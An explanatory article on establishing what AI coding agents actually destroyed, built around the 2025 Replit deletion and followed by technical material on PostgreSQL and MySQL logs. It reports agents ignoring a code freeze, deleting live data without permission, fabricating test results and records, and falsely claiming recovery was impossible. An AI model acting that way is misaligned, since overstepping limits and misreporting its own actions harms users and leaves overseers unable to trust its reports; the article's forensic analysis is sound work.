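# Recovering the true state of databases and file systems after destructive agent actions

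## What has to be reconstructed after an agent destroys data

In July 2025, an AI coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin ran the rollback anyway and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

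After a deletion like this, someone has to find out what changed and what survives before anyone can sensibly restore data. The agent's account may be wrong on both points. Databases, file systems and hosting platforms keep traces of changes for other reasons, such as recovering from a power cut. These traces are environment records, which the agent did not write as a report, so people can use them to check its account.

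Agents can destroy files as well as databases. Vanlightly's *Remediation* discusses the Replit case alongside one that came to light a few days later, in which Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, deleted a user's files. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers an allegation against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The figures in the headline work out to about 466 files a second. At that rate, a person can't follow the deletions as they happen and has to work out afterwards what was lost.

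### Agents, databases and files

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands and call outside services as well as produce text. A surrounding program, the harness, passes the model its instructions, carries out the commands it writes and feeds back the results until the task ends. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing such systems, defines evaluating "an agent" as evaluating the model and the harness together. The model generates the closing message of a session ("I have removed the test records") as it does all its other text, from whatever the harness has fed back. That may be a full listing of the affected data, a bare success code or a truncated error message.

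A database is an organised store of data whose reads and writes all go through one program. Most of the examples here come from PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source relational database system. Relational systems keep data in tables, and PostgreSQL's *Concepts* defines a table as a named collection of rows. One row might hold one customer's order, with columns for the date, price and address.

Changes to a database are made in transactions. PostgreSQL's *Transactions* describes a transaction as essentially a bundle of steps in a single all-or-nothing operation, so if a failure interrupts it, none of the steps takes effect. Committing a transaction makes its changes final and visible to other users. The database then guarantees that the changes will survive a crash, a property that PostgreSQL's *Glossary* lists as durability. This applies to deletions too, so if a database commits the removal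 of a thousand rows and then loses power, those rows will still be gone when it restarts.

The ROLLBACK command undoes everything a transaction has done, but only until the transaction commits, and it is easy to commit by accident. PostgreSQL runs any statement sent on its own as a separate transaction, according to Aalto University's *Transactions and Multi-Step Operations*, so under the usual settings a lone DELETE commits as soon as it succeeds. Hosting platforms also use the word "rollback" to mean replacing the current contents of a project or database with an earlier version, as in Lemkin's case. A platform may therefore be able to restore deleted data even when a warning that the deletion "cannot be rolled back" is correct about the database command.

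A file system stores named files in folders, which can contain other folders. PostgreSQL's manual describes this as a hierarchical database. But an ordinary file system does not usually group a long series of deletions into a transaction, so if a command to delete ten thousand files stops partway, the files it has already deleted stay deleted.

A backup is a copy of the data, kept separate from the original so that damage to one does not affect the other. A replica is a second database that stays in sync with the main one, mainly so that service can continue if the main one fails. It is not a backup, because it copies deletions along with every other change.

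### Statement, command, effect and recoverability

Accounts of these accidents tend not to distinguish four things: what the agent said, what its command specified, what the storage system did, and what can still be restored. Anthropic's guide distinguishes what an agent says from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the guide defines the outcome as whether a reservation exists in the database. A deletion requires further distinctions, and an invented case shows how much the four can differ.

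A small bookshop keeps its orders in a PostgreSQL table called *orders*. At 2 a.m. a nightly backup copies the whole database, with 1,000 rows in that table. Forty of them are dummy orders, left over from testing the checkout during the winter. At 11 a.m. the owner asks an agent to clear out the dummies, and the agent sends this command:

`DELETE FROM orders WHERE order_date < '2026-03-01';`

All forty dummies are older than 1 March, but so are 600 real orders. The database also has a rule that deleting an order deletes its entries in a second table, which lists the books in each order, so 1,500 rows disappear from there as well. The agent then reports that it has deleted all 1,000 orders, that no backup exists and that the loss is permanent. In fact, the 2 a.m. backup is intact. It contains everything the command removed except the refund marks that staff had added to twelve of the old orders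 that morning, after the backup was made.

The agent said that 1,000 orders were permanently lost. Its command specified the deletion of every order before a certain date, which came to 640 rows in one table, but the database deleted 2,140 rows from two tables. A restore can bring back all 2,140, though twelve of them will be out of date. Someone who had only the agent's message would overestimate the damage to the orders, miss the second table and perhaps never look for the backup.

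The owner's intent, to remove forty rows, is also separate, and some accidents begin when the command doesn't match the request. The agent in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* also deleted a year of lecture notes. In a case like that, the user's request is a poor guide to the damage, because a request to renumber pages wouldn't lead anyone to check whether the files still existed.

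In the bookshop, the command did more than it specified, but a command can also do less. Linux, the operating system on most servers, blocks the deletion of any file that an administrator has marked as immutable or that is on a read-only file system, and returns an error code. A database rolls back a whole transaction if one step fails. The harness's copy of a command is good evidence that the agent asked for a deletion, but investigators have to check the storage system to find out whether the deletion took place.

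Recoverability is the easiest of the four to get wrong, because it depends mostly on which copies exist outside the place where the damage happened. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported that an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, then announced that the database was destroyed and that it was to blame. Backups saved only some of the data, so neither "destroyed" nor "we have backups" would have fully described the owner's loss. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a worse case, in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season and left the show unable to air. A destructive command does not show whether other copies exist, so an agent that has not looked for them has no basis for saying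 that there are none.

### The four questions behind "true state"

The state of a database or file system is its full contents at one moment. Establishing the true state after an accident means answering four questions:

1. What was the data before the agent acted?
2. What is it now?
3. Which of the differences did the agent cause?
4. What is recoverable?

The state of the data just before an agent's destructive command is harder to reconstruct than it looks, because a live system keeps changing. Suppose a bookshop employee deleted three cancelled April orders at 9 a.m. The orders table had 997 rows just before the agent's command, but nobody copied it at that moment. The command left 357 rows, and five new orders have since brought the total to 362.

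The only earlier copy is the 2 a.m. backup. Compared with it, the live table is missing 643 orders and has five new ones. The employee legitimately deleted three of the missing orders, so the agent isn't responsible for all 643. The comparison also doesn't show the twelve refunds, because those orders are gone from the live table and the backup has them from before they were marked as refunded. A backup only records the data as it was when the backup ran. If the database keeps a log of changes, that log can show what happened between the backup and the accident.

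To restore the database correctly, the owner has to know which changes the agent made. If the owner replaced the live database with the 2 a.m. copy, the three cancelled orders would return, the five new ones would vanish and twelve customers might get a second refund. Nothing in the two sets of rows distinguishes the employee's three deletions from the agent's 640, so the owner also needs a record of who sent which command and when.

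To be useful, a statement of what is recoverable usually has to name the data, the moment to which it can be restored, who can restore it and the date after which it can't be restored. For the bookshop, the statement would be roughly that anyone with access to the backup can restore 640 orders and their 1,500 entries, as they stood at 2 a.m., for as long as the shop keeps the backup. The agent claimed that the loss was permanent but gave none of these details, so the owner could check the claim only by looking for the data.

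### What "deleted" can mean

Most storage systems delete data by hiding it, which is quick, and leave its physical removal for later or to chance. "Deleted" can therefore describe at least four conditions, and the chances of recovery differ considerably between them.

A database may merely mark a deleted row as dead rather than erase it. *MVCC and VACUUM* (rhaas, 2017) describes two ways to handle a changed row. The database can move the old version elsewhere and put the new one in its place, or it can leave the old version where it is and store the new one elsewhere. Products differ in which they use, so where to look for old data depends on the product. PostgreSQL leaves old versions where they are. It has to keep them for a while because transactions that started earlier may still need to see them. Once no running transaction can see a version, it is dead.

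Dead does not yet mean gone. Deleted rows stay physically in the table until a clean-up operation called VACUUM runs, according to PostgreSQL's *VACUUM*, and a background process normally starts that operation automatically from time to time. Even then the usual form of VACUUM just frees the space for new rows in the same table. Ordinary queries skip dead rows throughout, so an agent that checks its work with a query will see an empty table both when the old rows are still on the disk and when they are not. (Commands that drop a whole table are another matter, since PostgreSQL then removes the files that held it.)

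On Linux and similar systems, a folder is in effect a list of names, each pointing to a file, and the system call that deletes a file, unlink, removes one name from that list. If the file has other names, they still work. If the name was the last one but a program still has the file open, the file continues to exist until that program closes it. The system releases the space for reuse only when the file has no names left and no program has it open, according to the Linux manual page *unlink(2)*. The call returns zero when it succeeds, so an agent that receives zero can conclude that the name is gone, but not whether the contents are.

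With rented storage, a third possibility is that an entry has disappeared from the provider's catalogue. Customers of a cloud provider have no direct access to the disks. They see a list of volumes and backups on a web dashboard, or through the programming interface (API) that their agents use. When an item leaves that list, they can no longer reach it, even if the provider still has the data. Replit's help page *Data Recovery* describes a case that involves no accident. When a user restores a backup, the database switches to the backup's contents. Replit does not delete the previous data, but the user can get it back only with the help of the company's support staff, and someone relying on the dashboard alone could easily think it was lost.

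Finally, new data may have overwritten the old bytes, in which case the old contents are, for practical purposes, gone from that spot on the disk. Ordinary deletion does not overwrite data by itself, so organisations that discard old disks need a separate procedure to remove the data. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines sanitization as a process that makes access to the data infeasible for a given level of effort. The first edition (Kissel, Scholl and colleagues, 2006) explains that this is needed because a residual magnetic, optical or electrical trace of deleted data can stay on the medium, and someone might retrieve it.

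Overwriting affects a single copy of the data, and on a busy system it can follow from the other kinds of deletion without anyone intending it. A minute after the agent's command, the bookshop's 640 orders were dead rows, still on the disk. By the evening, VACUUM may have freed their space and new orders may have filled some of it, but the 2 a.m. backup would be as good as it was at noon.

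## The Replit deletion of July 2025 and the rollback that worked

Jason Lemkin invests in software companies but does not write code. On 10 July 2025 he began building an app for SaaStr by telling Replit's agent in plain English what he wanted, which enthusiasts call vibe coding. He posted about the work on X nearly every day, and almost everything outsiders know about the case comes from those posts and the attached screenshots of the agent's messages. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. Replit does not appear to have published any logs.

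### From the first prompt to the rollback

The app was meant to be a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company article whose opening appears in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025), a day-by-day reconstruction on a security company's blog, reports that on 13 July the agent started adding invented people to the database and overwriting it without asking. On 16 July the agent admitted that it had made up test results. The next day, which TechTarget counts as Day 8, Lemkin complained that the agent had spent the whole day covering up bugs with fake data and reports.

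By then he had declared a code freeze, an order to leave the app alone. Software companies usually enforce a freeze by taking away people's permission to make changes, but Lemkin's consisted of text in replit.md, a file of standing instructions. The agent was to make no more changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. Nothing on the platform stopped it from acting anyway, and according to the account of the incident on SaaStr's own site, nobody could have enforced a true freeze on Replit as it then was. On 20 July Lemkin made the same complaint on X, and by his account the agent broke another freeze seconds later.

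The deletion happened on the night of 17 to 18 July. Gil, in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, puts it on day 8, while Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* puts it on day 9. The dates probably differ because a single session ran from one day into the next. In his post of Friday 18 July, headed Day 9, Lemkin recounts "yesterday" and ends with the loss of the database, and Rebholz says he was working past midnight.

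The agent first said that something had happened to the database since Lemkin last logged in. The database had worked then but now "appears empty", according to the screenshots quoted in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*. Under questioning, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and run the database command `npm run db:push` without permission. It said this had destroyed all the production data, the live records the app depended on, and listed 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies. When Lemkin asked it to rate the severity out of 100, it answered 95.

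The agent also wrote categorically to Lemkin that Replit's rollback did not support databases and that it had destroyed every version anyway. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, it added that there were no automatic backups. Lemkin announced that he would never trust Replit again, then tried the rollback. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote, in a post that LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces and dates to 18 July. The Register dates it to 19 July, but its dates for other posts also run a day late, probably because of time zones. If LatestLY's dates are right, Lemkin made the deletion public and reported the recovery on the same day.

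### Masad's reply and the changes at Replit

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied on Sunday 20 July. He confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, and called this unacceptable. He wrote that Replit had backups and a "one-click restore" for a project's entire state, and that the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documentation. According to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, he had already contacted Lemkin on Friday morning. He promised a refund and a postmortem. Lemkin answered the same day: "Mega improvements - love it!"

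Replit does not seem to have published the postmortem. The closest thing is a 589-word post on its blog from 29 July. Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), a digest of company blogs, describes the post as a round-up of safety features intended to prevent problems like Lemkin's. A round-up of features does not establish which command ran, when it ran or what the restore recovered.

Replit's main change was to give each app two databases, one for development and one for live customer data. The company acknowledged in its announcement, carried by PulseAugur, that each app had until then used a single database for both. Anything the agent tried while building an app could therefore affect real records. According to SaaStr's account, the team had never imagined that the preview and the live app shared a database. Replit launched the separation on 21 July, in beta and for new apps first, and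 promised to migrate existing apps automatically.

A program reads its database's address from a setting called `DATABASE_URL`. According to Replit's current documentation, this setting has one value in the published app and another in the workspace where the agent operates, so a destructive command from the agent normally reaches only the development data. This separation protects live data much better than a freeze written into a text file, because it works even when the model does not follow its instructions.

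In spring 2025, Replit announced that it was confining its agent at the operating-system level so that the agent could not accidentally erase key files, according to Plushcap's summary of the company's post on safer vibe coding. This would not have helped Lemkin, whose agent had legitimate access to the database.

Replit's *August 1, 2025* (2025), a changelog entry, announced two smaller changes: the agent could now consult Replit's documentation, and a redesigned database pane made the two databases easier to tell apart. The chat-only mode that Masad had promised arrived later as Plan Mode, which lets users discuss plans without the agent changing anything. According to Replit, the two databases have run on different infrastructure since 4 December 2025, and each has its own recovery method.

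### Did the agent delete the data?

Masad's post is the best evidence that the agent deleted the database. He had access to the platform's records and no obvious reason to blame his own product for something it had not done. The agent's confession is weaker evidence, partly because of how Lemkin obtained it. He asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?", and the agent said yes and repeated most of his sentence back to him. A model has little to push it toward any other answer when an angry user has just told it what it did wrong. Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, argues that forcing a model to admit a mistake is a really bad idea, and notes that Lemkin even had the agent write a grovelling apology to Replit's support team.

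The command named in the confession, `npm run db:push`, also does not show what ran, because each project defines that shortcut for itself. The agent mentioned Drizzle, a toolkit that connects JavaScript programs to databases, so it presumably ran Drizzle's push command. *Stop your AI agent dropping your database*, by Prisma, which makes a rival toolkit, describes commands of this type as updating a database to match the schema (the definition of the tables and their columns) in the code. A push can remove a table and everything in it if the code no longer mentions that table, but it changes nothing if the code and the database already agree.

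But the agent wrote that it ran the command because the database already appeared empty, and that it thought the command was safe because Drizzle had reported "No changes detected". If both statements are true, the push it confessed to probably deleted nothing because the records were already gone. An earlier push could have removed them, or a test that clears the tables before it runs. The Register reports that Lemkin later found Replit could not guarantee that it would run a unit test without deleting a database. The agent may also have gotten the order of events wrong. SaaStr's account follows the agent in placing the queries that returned no records before the destructive commands, but it does not explain what had emptied the database.

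The agent wrote that it had destroyed months of work, and 80 Level repeated the figure in its headline. Lemkin had started the app eight days before, so "months" cannot describe the work on the app, though the contacts may have taken longer to collect. The counts of executives and companies also became public through the agent's message, but SaaStr later gave the same numbers in its own name.

### Did rollback cover databases?

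Replit could roll back databases, and had advertised this since May 2025, two months before the deletion, when it launched App History, a timeline of an app's earlier versions. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025), a post on the blog of Neon, which supplied Replit's PostgreSQL databases, explains how the feature worked. Whenever the user or the agent created a checkpoint, for instance after finishing a feature or publishing the app, Replit added an entry to the timeline covering both the code and the database. Neon kept a history of every change to the data, typically for up to seven days, and Replit could restore the database to any moment in that window.

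A user could preview an old version before rolling back to it. To preview a checkpoint from three days earlier, Replit asked Neon for a branch, a side copy of the database as of that checkpoint's timestamp, which Neon could open immediately without duplicating all the data. Replit connected a temporary copy of the app to the branch so that nothing the user did in the preview could affect the live records. It also loaded the code and the agent's memory from the same moment. If the user chose to roll back, Replit replaced the current database with the branch.

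Replit's public quick-start documentation also described rollbacks for ordinary users. The Stack quotes a passage in which a rollback reverts the app to a checkpoint and discards everything after it, including "any database changes and AI conversation context". The agent's claim contradicted this documentation.

In July 2025 the rollback also applied to live data, because the development database and the live database were the same. This shared database had also exposed Lemkin's records to the agent. The phrase "entire development environment" in that passage may have suggested to a careful reader that the rollback doesn't affect live data.

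The agent's claim may once have been true. Soto presents database coverage as new in App History and describes the older rollback as a way to return to previous versions of the code. A model that had learned about Replit from older material and had no access to current documentation could easily have described the product as it was before May. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it fits Masad's statement about the missing documentation.

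### Had the agent destroyed every version?

The rollback worked, so at least one earlier version of the database had survived. The claim that none had was implausible anyway, because a database command acts on the data the database currently holds, and under App History the older states were in a history that Neon maintained. The agent would have needed some way to delete that history too, and there is no mention of such a step in the messages Lemkin made public.

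A seven-day history, counted back from the early hours of 18 July, would have reached 11 July, the second day of Lemkin's experiment, and covered most of the project. App History shows that Replit offered the kind of rollback the agent had ruled out. But no report of Lemkin's recovery names Neon or App History, and Masad referred only to backups and a one-click restore, so it is unclear which mechanism restored the data.

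The statement that no automatic backups existed was also contradicted. Masad wrote that Replit had them, and heise online reports that a backup was available and could be imported.

### Where the reports disagree

Reports differ on who recovered the data. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered it "manually", and Gil also writes that he retrieved it himself. HackerNoon's *AI Coding Assistants Learn Some Manners with Read-Only Mode* and the Fast Company article credit Replit with restoring the database. According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), Replit later confirmed a restore from a backup.

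Lemkin's post is the earliest account and the only firsthand one, and in it he reports that the rollback worked. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers* and Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again* both follow that version. "Manually" is compatible with it if Fortune meant that Lemkin started the rollback himself instead of relying on the agent. "Replit restored it" is also compatible, since Replit is the name of both the company and the product he would have used for the rollback. Masad's "one-click restore" describes what the platform offers every customer, and he did not say that Lemkin's recovery took one click. Whether Replit's staff helped is least certain, because Masad offered assistance on the Friday morning and no report establishes whether Lemkin had already recovered the data by then.

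The sources conflict more seriously over the invented records, because the order of events changes what the agent seems to have been doing. In a LinkedIn video, Lemkin mentioned a database of about 4,000 fictional people, which The Register lists among the agent's other errors. *Oopsie Replit AI deletes massive amounts of code and data*, a newsletter item from Leo's Lightbulbs, reports that the agent wiped the live database first and then made up about 4,000 accounts to hide the damage. SFist also reports that the agent fabricated user data to cover up the deletion.

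The dates are evidence against the claim that the agent invented people to cover up the deletion. Gil and Rebholz both report that the agent was inventing people by 13 July, at least four days before the deletion. Lemkin complained on 17 July that the agent was using fake data to cover up bugs in the app. The deletion followed within hours, so someone retelling the story could easily have connected the two. No source gives a date for the 4,000-record database itself, so a later batch of fake people remains possible, but Lemkin's widely quoted posts do not mention fake people filling the emptied tables.

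Some reports also repeated the agent's false claim as fact. An AI-generated explanation in the OECD incident monitor's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss". The AI-drafted takeaways in Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company's Entire Database and Lies About it* state that there was no rollback option, and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* says the agent deleted the database "without warning or rollback". Someone who read only these summaries would think that Lemkin never got his data back.

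### Deception or an unread manual

Lemkin treated the false claim as the worst part of the incident. SaaStr's account classes it as deception and says it "nearly prevented data recovery", and he asked on X why Replit had lied. He had reasons to think it was a lie, since the agent had spent days producing fake test results, had admitted to being "lazy and deceptive", and had first presented the empty database as something it had merely come across. Vanlightly reads the case as two failures by the agent, which caused the damage and then gave bad advice about repairing it.

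The same SaaStr account contains the best argument against deliberate deception. It lists, as one of the causes, that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback, and so could not have guided a user to the right recovery method. To lie about the rollback, the agent would have needed some idea that it worked. An agent trying to cover up the deletion would also seem to gain little by announcing that the loss was total. Replit attributed the claim to "hallucination", the usual term for a model stating falsehoods fluently.

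Missing documentation could explain a wrong statement about what Replit's rollback supports, but it doesn't explain the agent's claim, "I destroyed all versions." That claim was about the agent's own actions, and the agent didn't need a manual to avoid making it.

Sceptics blamed Lemkin. The Stack asked whether he was gullible or trolling for engagement, doubted that a project a few days old deserved the word "production", and called the affair a storm in a teacup. On this view, Replit had documented a rollback feature for exactly this situation, and Lemkin trusted the model over the manual. He partly agreed, telling Fortune that, knowing what he now knew about these systems, he would have challenged the agent's claim and found that it was wrong.

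The answer was easy to find, as the sceptics say, but Replit marketed its product to people without coding skills, and the agent was the obvious place for them to ask for help. The company's remedy was to make the agent search the documentation, which would have been an odd priority if the only fault lay with a customer who hadn't read it. Lemkin tried the rollback against the agent's advice, so the false claim that the data was gone seems to have misled him only for some hours. A more trusting user, or one who waited until the kept history had expired, could have lost everything.

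### What the working rollback proves

The rollback proves that the agent was wrong when it told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. An earlier state existed at the time, and the platform could restore it. This conclusion does not require trusting Lemkin's or Masad's view of the agent, or knowing how the restore worked internally.

The successful rollback doesn't show why the agent said what it did. An agent that knew about the backups could have made the same statement as one that had never heard of them, and the rollback would have worked in either case. The rollback also doesn't identify the command that removed the records. Restoring an earlier state shows that the data existed at that point, but not whether the push, a test or something else emptied the tables afterwards.

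The restore may not have brought back every row. Neither Lemkin nor Replit seems to have published the time of the checkpoint or a count of the records after the restore, so outsiders cannot tell how much recent data the restore missed. Any fictional people in the database at the checkpoint would have returned along with the real executives, so even a matching total of 1,206 would not have proved that every real record was back. Checking this would have required an ordered, timestamped log of the individual changes to the database.

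## Write-ahead logs as a record of changes

Most databases keep an ordered log of individual changes to recover from crashes. A database changes copies of its data in memory, which is fast, and writes the results to disk later. A power cut erases the memory, so before the database alters the stored data, it writes a description of the change to a separate file, the write-ahead log, which it uses to repair the data after a crash. Because writing the entry is part of making the change, an agent can't normally delete a row without leaving a record, regardless of what it later tells the user.

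### Why databases log a change first

A database stores its rows in pages, which are blocks of a fixed size (normally 8 kB in PostgreSQL). A transaction that changes fifty rows may alter fifty pages in different parts of the disk, and writing them all out before every commit would be slow. Adding a few entries to the end of a log file is much quicker. As Postgres Pro's *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)* explains, the database can then write the pages later, because it can redo from the log any change that had not reached them before a crash.

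*ARIES* (1992), by Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, states the two rules that make this safe. ARIES is a recovery method developed at IBM and used by Db2, Microsoft SQL Server and many other database systems. First, the database may not overwrite a page on disk until the log on disk contains what it would need to undo the change. Otherwise a crash could leave part of an unfinished transaction in the data, with no way to remove it. Second, a transaction has not committed until the log on disk contains everything needed to redo its changes and a record of the commit.

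PostgreSQL lets administrators relax the rule about commits to gain speed by turning off `synchronous_commit`, which makes the server report success before the log reaches the disk. The delay is at most three times a setting that defaults to 200 milliseconds, according to PostgreSQL's *Write Ahead Log*, so a crash within about 0.6 seconds can undo a transaction that the server had already confirmed. An agent could then correctly report a deletion, and the rows would still be there after the restart. PostgreSQL's *WAL Internals* warns that some disk drives report a successful write when they have only cached the data, which can have a worse effect because a power failure can then leave the database corrupt.

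### How ARIES recovers a database

Every record in an ARIES log has a log position, typically its address in the log, so later records always have higher positions. Each data page stores the position of the record for its most recent change. The database compares the two positions to determine whether a page already includes a given change.

A log record also identifies the transaction and the page, and points to the transaction's previous record. The rest of the record is redo information, for making the change again, and undo information, for reversing it. The database can log these as values (the price was 80 and is now 0) or as an operation (subtract 80 from the price). An operation is enough for recovery, but an investigator who finds only "subtract 80" also has to know the price at some other moment to work out what it was before the change.

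From time to time the database writes a checkpoint to the log. In ARIES, this is a list of the unfinished transactions and of the pages whose latest changes are still only in memory. After a crash, recovery makes three passes over the log:

1. **Analysis.** The database reads forward from the last checkpoint to the end of the log and brings both lists up to date. It now knows which transactions never committed and how far back it has to start redoing changes.
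2. **Redo.** It reads forward again and reapplies every change that is missing from its page, which is the case when the page's log position is lower than the record's. It does this for unfinished transactions too.
3. **Undo.** It reads backward and reverses the changes of the unfinished transactions, newest first.

During recovery, the database first redoes the changes in its log, including those it will then undo. Mohan and colleagues call this repeating history, and it returns the database to the exact state it was in when it crashed. The undo pass can then reverse changes without checking whether each one had reached the disk. Each reversal gets its own log record, which points to the next change still to be undone, so a second crash during recovery doesn't make the database reverse the same change twice.

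Mohan and colleagues illustrate this with a transaction that makes changes 1 through 4 to one page, reverses 4 and then 3, and makes changes 5 and 6 before the system fails. The copy of the page on disk includes only changes 1 and 2. The redo pass applies changes 3 and 4, the reversals of 4 and 3, and changes 5 and 6, in that order. The undo pass then reverses 6, 5, 2 and 1. It skips 3 and 4 because the log already contains their reversals.

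A write-ahead log contains changes that never took effect. A deletion record therefore shows only that a deletion was attempted, unless the log also contains the commit record for the same transaction. If the transaction did commit, crash recovery won't undo the deletion, because the redo pass will at most repeat it.

Unlike an ARIES log, PostgreSQL's log has no undo information. According to pbmstrk's *postgres wal*, PostgreSQL doesn't need any, because it leaves old row versions in the table and readers ignore whatever an aborted transaction wrote. This doesn't affect recovery, but it does affect an investigation, because an ARIES log's undo information could have included the old price.

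### Two changed rows in PostgreSQL

Suppose the bookshop also has a table called *books*, in which row 17 is a travel guide and row 18 is an atlas priced at 80. An agent runs this transaction:

```
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM books WHERE id = 17;
UPDATE books SET price = 0 WHERE id = 18;
COMMIT;
```

In PostgreSQL it would leave three main records, shown here in simplified form with invented numbers:

| Log position | Transaction | Record | Contents |
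|---|---|---|---|
| 0/05A00100 | 751 | Delete | Table file 16388, page 3, slot 5 |
| 0/05A00138 | 751 | Update | Same page, old version in slot 6, new version in slot 9 |
| 0/05A00180 | 751 | Commit | Date and time |

A log position in PostgreSQL is a byte offset from the start of the log, written in hexadecimal. Subtracting the first position from the second gives 38 in hexadecimal, so the delete record and any padding after it take up 56 bytes. That is too small to hold a description of a travel guide, and the record contains none of the row's contents.

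PostgreSQL comes with a program that prints the log in readable form. According to PostgreSQL's *pg_waldump*, the program can select the records of one transaction, one table or one stretch of the log, and is mainly useful for debugging or education. The page warns that the output can be wrong while the server is running, so it is safer to copy the log files and read the copies. The program needs access to the server's data directory, which customers of a hosted database usually don't have.

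The printout would not contain the number 17. It identifies a row by its location in a file, so someone has to look at the page to find out which book was in slot 5. It also omits the old price of 80. PostgreSQL logs what it needs to repeat a change, and a row's location is enough to repeat a deletion.

The missing contents may still be elsewhere in the log. PostgreSQL logged the entire travel guide row when somebody first added it, so the contents can be recovered from that record if the log goes back far enough. The log may also contain a complete copy of the page, because by default PostgreSQL logs one the first time a page changes after a checkpoint, in case a crash interrupts the writing of the page itself. A deletion only marks the old row, so if the agent's transaction had been the first to change page 3 since the last checkpoint, the copy would normally have included both the travel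 guide and the atlas at its old price. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, pg_waldump can save these page copies as separate files, with the log position in each file name.

### Logical decoding and replica identity

PostgreSQL can also turn its log into changes to named tables and columns. *Logical Decoding Concepts* describes the result as readable without detailed knowledge of the database's internal state. For transaction 751, the output would be roughly "delete from *books* the row with id 17" and "update *books*, the row with id 18 now has price 0".

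Logical decoding needs more information than PostgreSQL logs by default. The setting `wal_level` controls how much is logged. Its default, `replica`, is enough for crash recovery and for rebuilding the database from a backup, and the next level, `logical`, adds what decoding needs. Administrators used to have to change the setting and restart the server, but the current version, 19, raises the level automatically when someone creates the first logical replication slot, a marker that tracks how far a reader of the log has got. PostgreSQL can't add information to records it has already written, and a new slot can't decode changes made before it was created, so the bookshop's owner would have needed a slot before the agent ran its transaction.

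Each table also has a setting called its replica identity, which determines how much of the old row PostgreSQL logs. Its original purpose is to let a second database find the row that it should change or delete. PostgreSQL's documentation gives four options. The default logs the old values of the primary key, the column or columns that uniquely identify a row. The others log the old values of the columns in another unique index, of every column (`FULL`), or of no columns (`NOTHING`). The setting affects the log only when logical replication is in use.

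With the default identity, decoding the example would yield the key of the deleted row and the new version of the atlas, but not the title of the travel guide or the old price. With `FULL`, it would yield all of these. Paquier (2014) demonstrated the four options when they were new in PostgreSQL 9.4. AWS warns that `FULL` roughly doubles the size of the log record for each update, and increases it further if the table contains large values that PostgreSQL stores separately. A shop that chose its settings for speed would therefore probably not have the old price in its log.

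If a table has no usable identity and someone only decodes the log, the output reports a deletion but omits which row was deleted, as Illuminated Computing's *Postgres REPLICA IDENTITY* (2024) notes. If the table belongs to a publication, a set of changes that PostgreSQL sends to other databases, the server refuses updates and deletions, according to PostgreSQL's *Publication*. In that case, the agent's DELETE would have failed with an error, and the travel guide would still be in the shop's table.

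### MySQL's binary log

MySQL's usual storage engine, InnoDB, keeps a write-ahead log for crash recovery. MySQL also writes a separate binary log as transactions commit. Replicas use the binary log to repeat the changes, as do administrators restoring a backup. Transactions that InnoDB rolled back do not normally appear in it, so a deletion found there is much more likely to have taken effect than one found in PostgreSQL's write-ahead log without a commit record.

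In the default row-based format, the binary log contains the changed rows. It stores each updated row as it was before and after the change, and each deleted row as it was before the deletion. In the example, the log would therefore contain all of row 17 and both the old and new prices of row 18. The mysqlbinlog program can print these changes as something close to SQL, but it numbers the columns instead of naming them, so the reader has to know that the third column is the price.

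Administrators can save space by setting `binlog_row_image` to `minimal`. The log then normally contains the key of each changed row and the new values of the columns that changed. They can also choose the statement-based format, in which MySQL logs the text of the command and no old values at all. Depending on the settings, the same two changes leave very different amounts of evidence:

| Log and setting | Deleted row 17 | Changed row 18 |
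|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL, default level | Its place in the file | Its place and at least the changed bytes |
| PostgreSQL, logical level, default identity | Its key | Its key and the new price |
| PostgreSQL, logical level, full identity | The entire row | The old and new prices |
| MySQL, row-based, full image | The entire row | The old and new prices |
| MySQL, row-based, minimal image | Its key | Its key and the new price |

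### Dropped and truncated tables

The commands that destroy the most data often record little of it in the log. DROP TABLE removes a table, and TRUNCATE empties one in a single step. Logging every row they remove would slow them down, and crash recovery doesn't require it. ARIES, the recovery method that Mohan and colleagues published in 1992, avoids logging the complete contents of a dropped object. It waits until the transaction is certain to commit before it erases the file, and then logs only the file's removal.

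PostgreSQL works similarly. Postgres Pro's training material lists the creation and deletion of files among the operations that PostgreSQL logs. If an agent dropped a table with a million rows, the log would contain a commit record that lists the table's file for removal. It would also contain some deletions from the system tables that store the names and columns of all other tables. Someone who only counted delete records might conclude that the agent had removed a few dozen rows.

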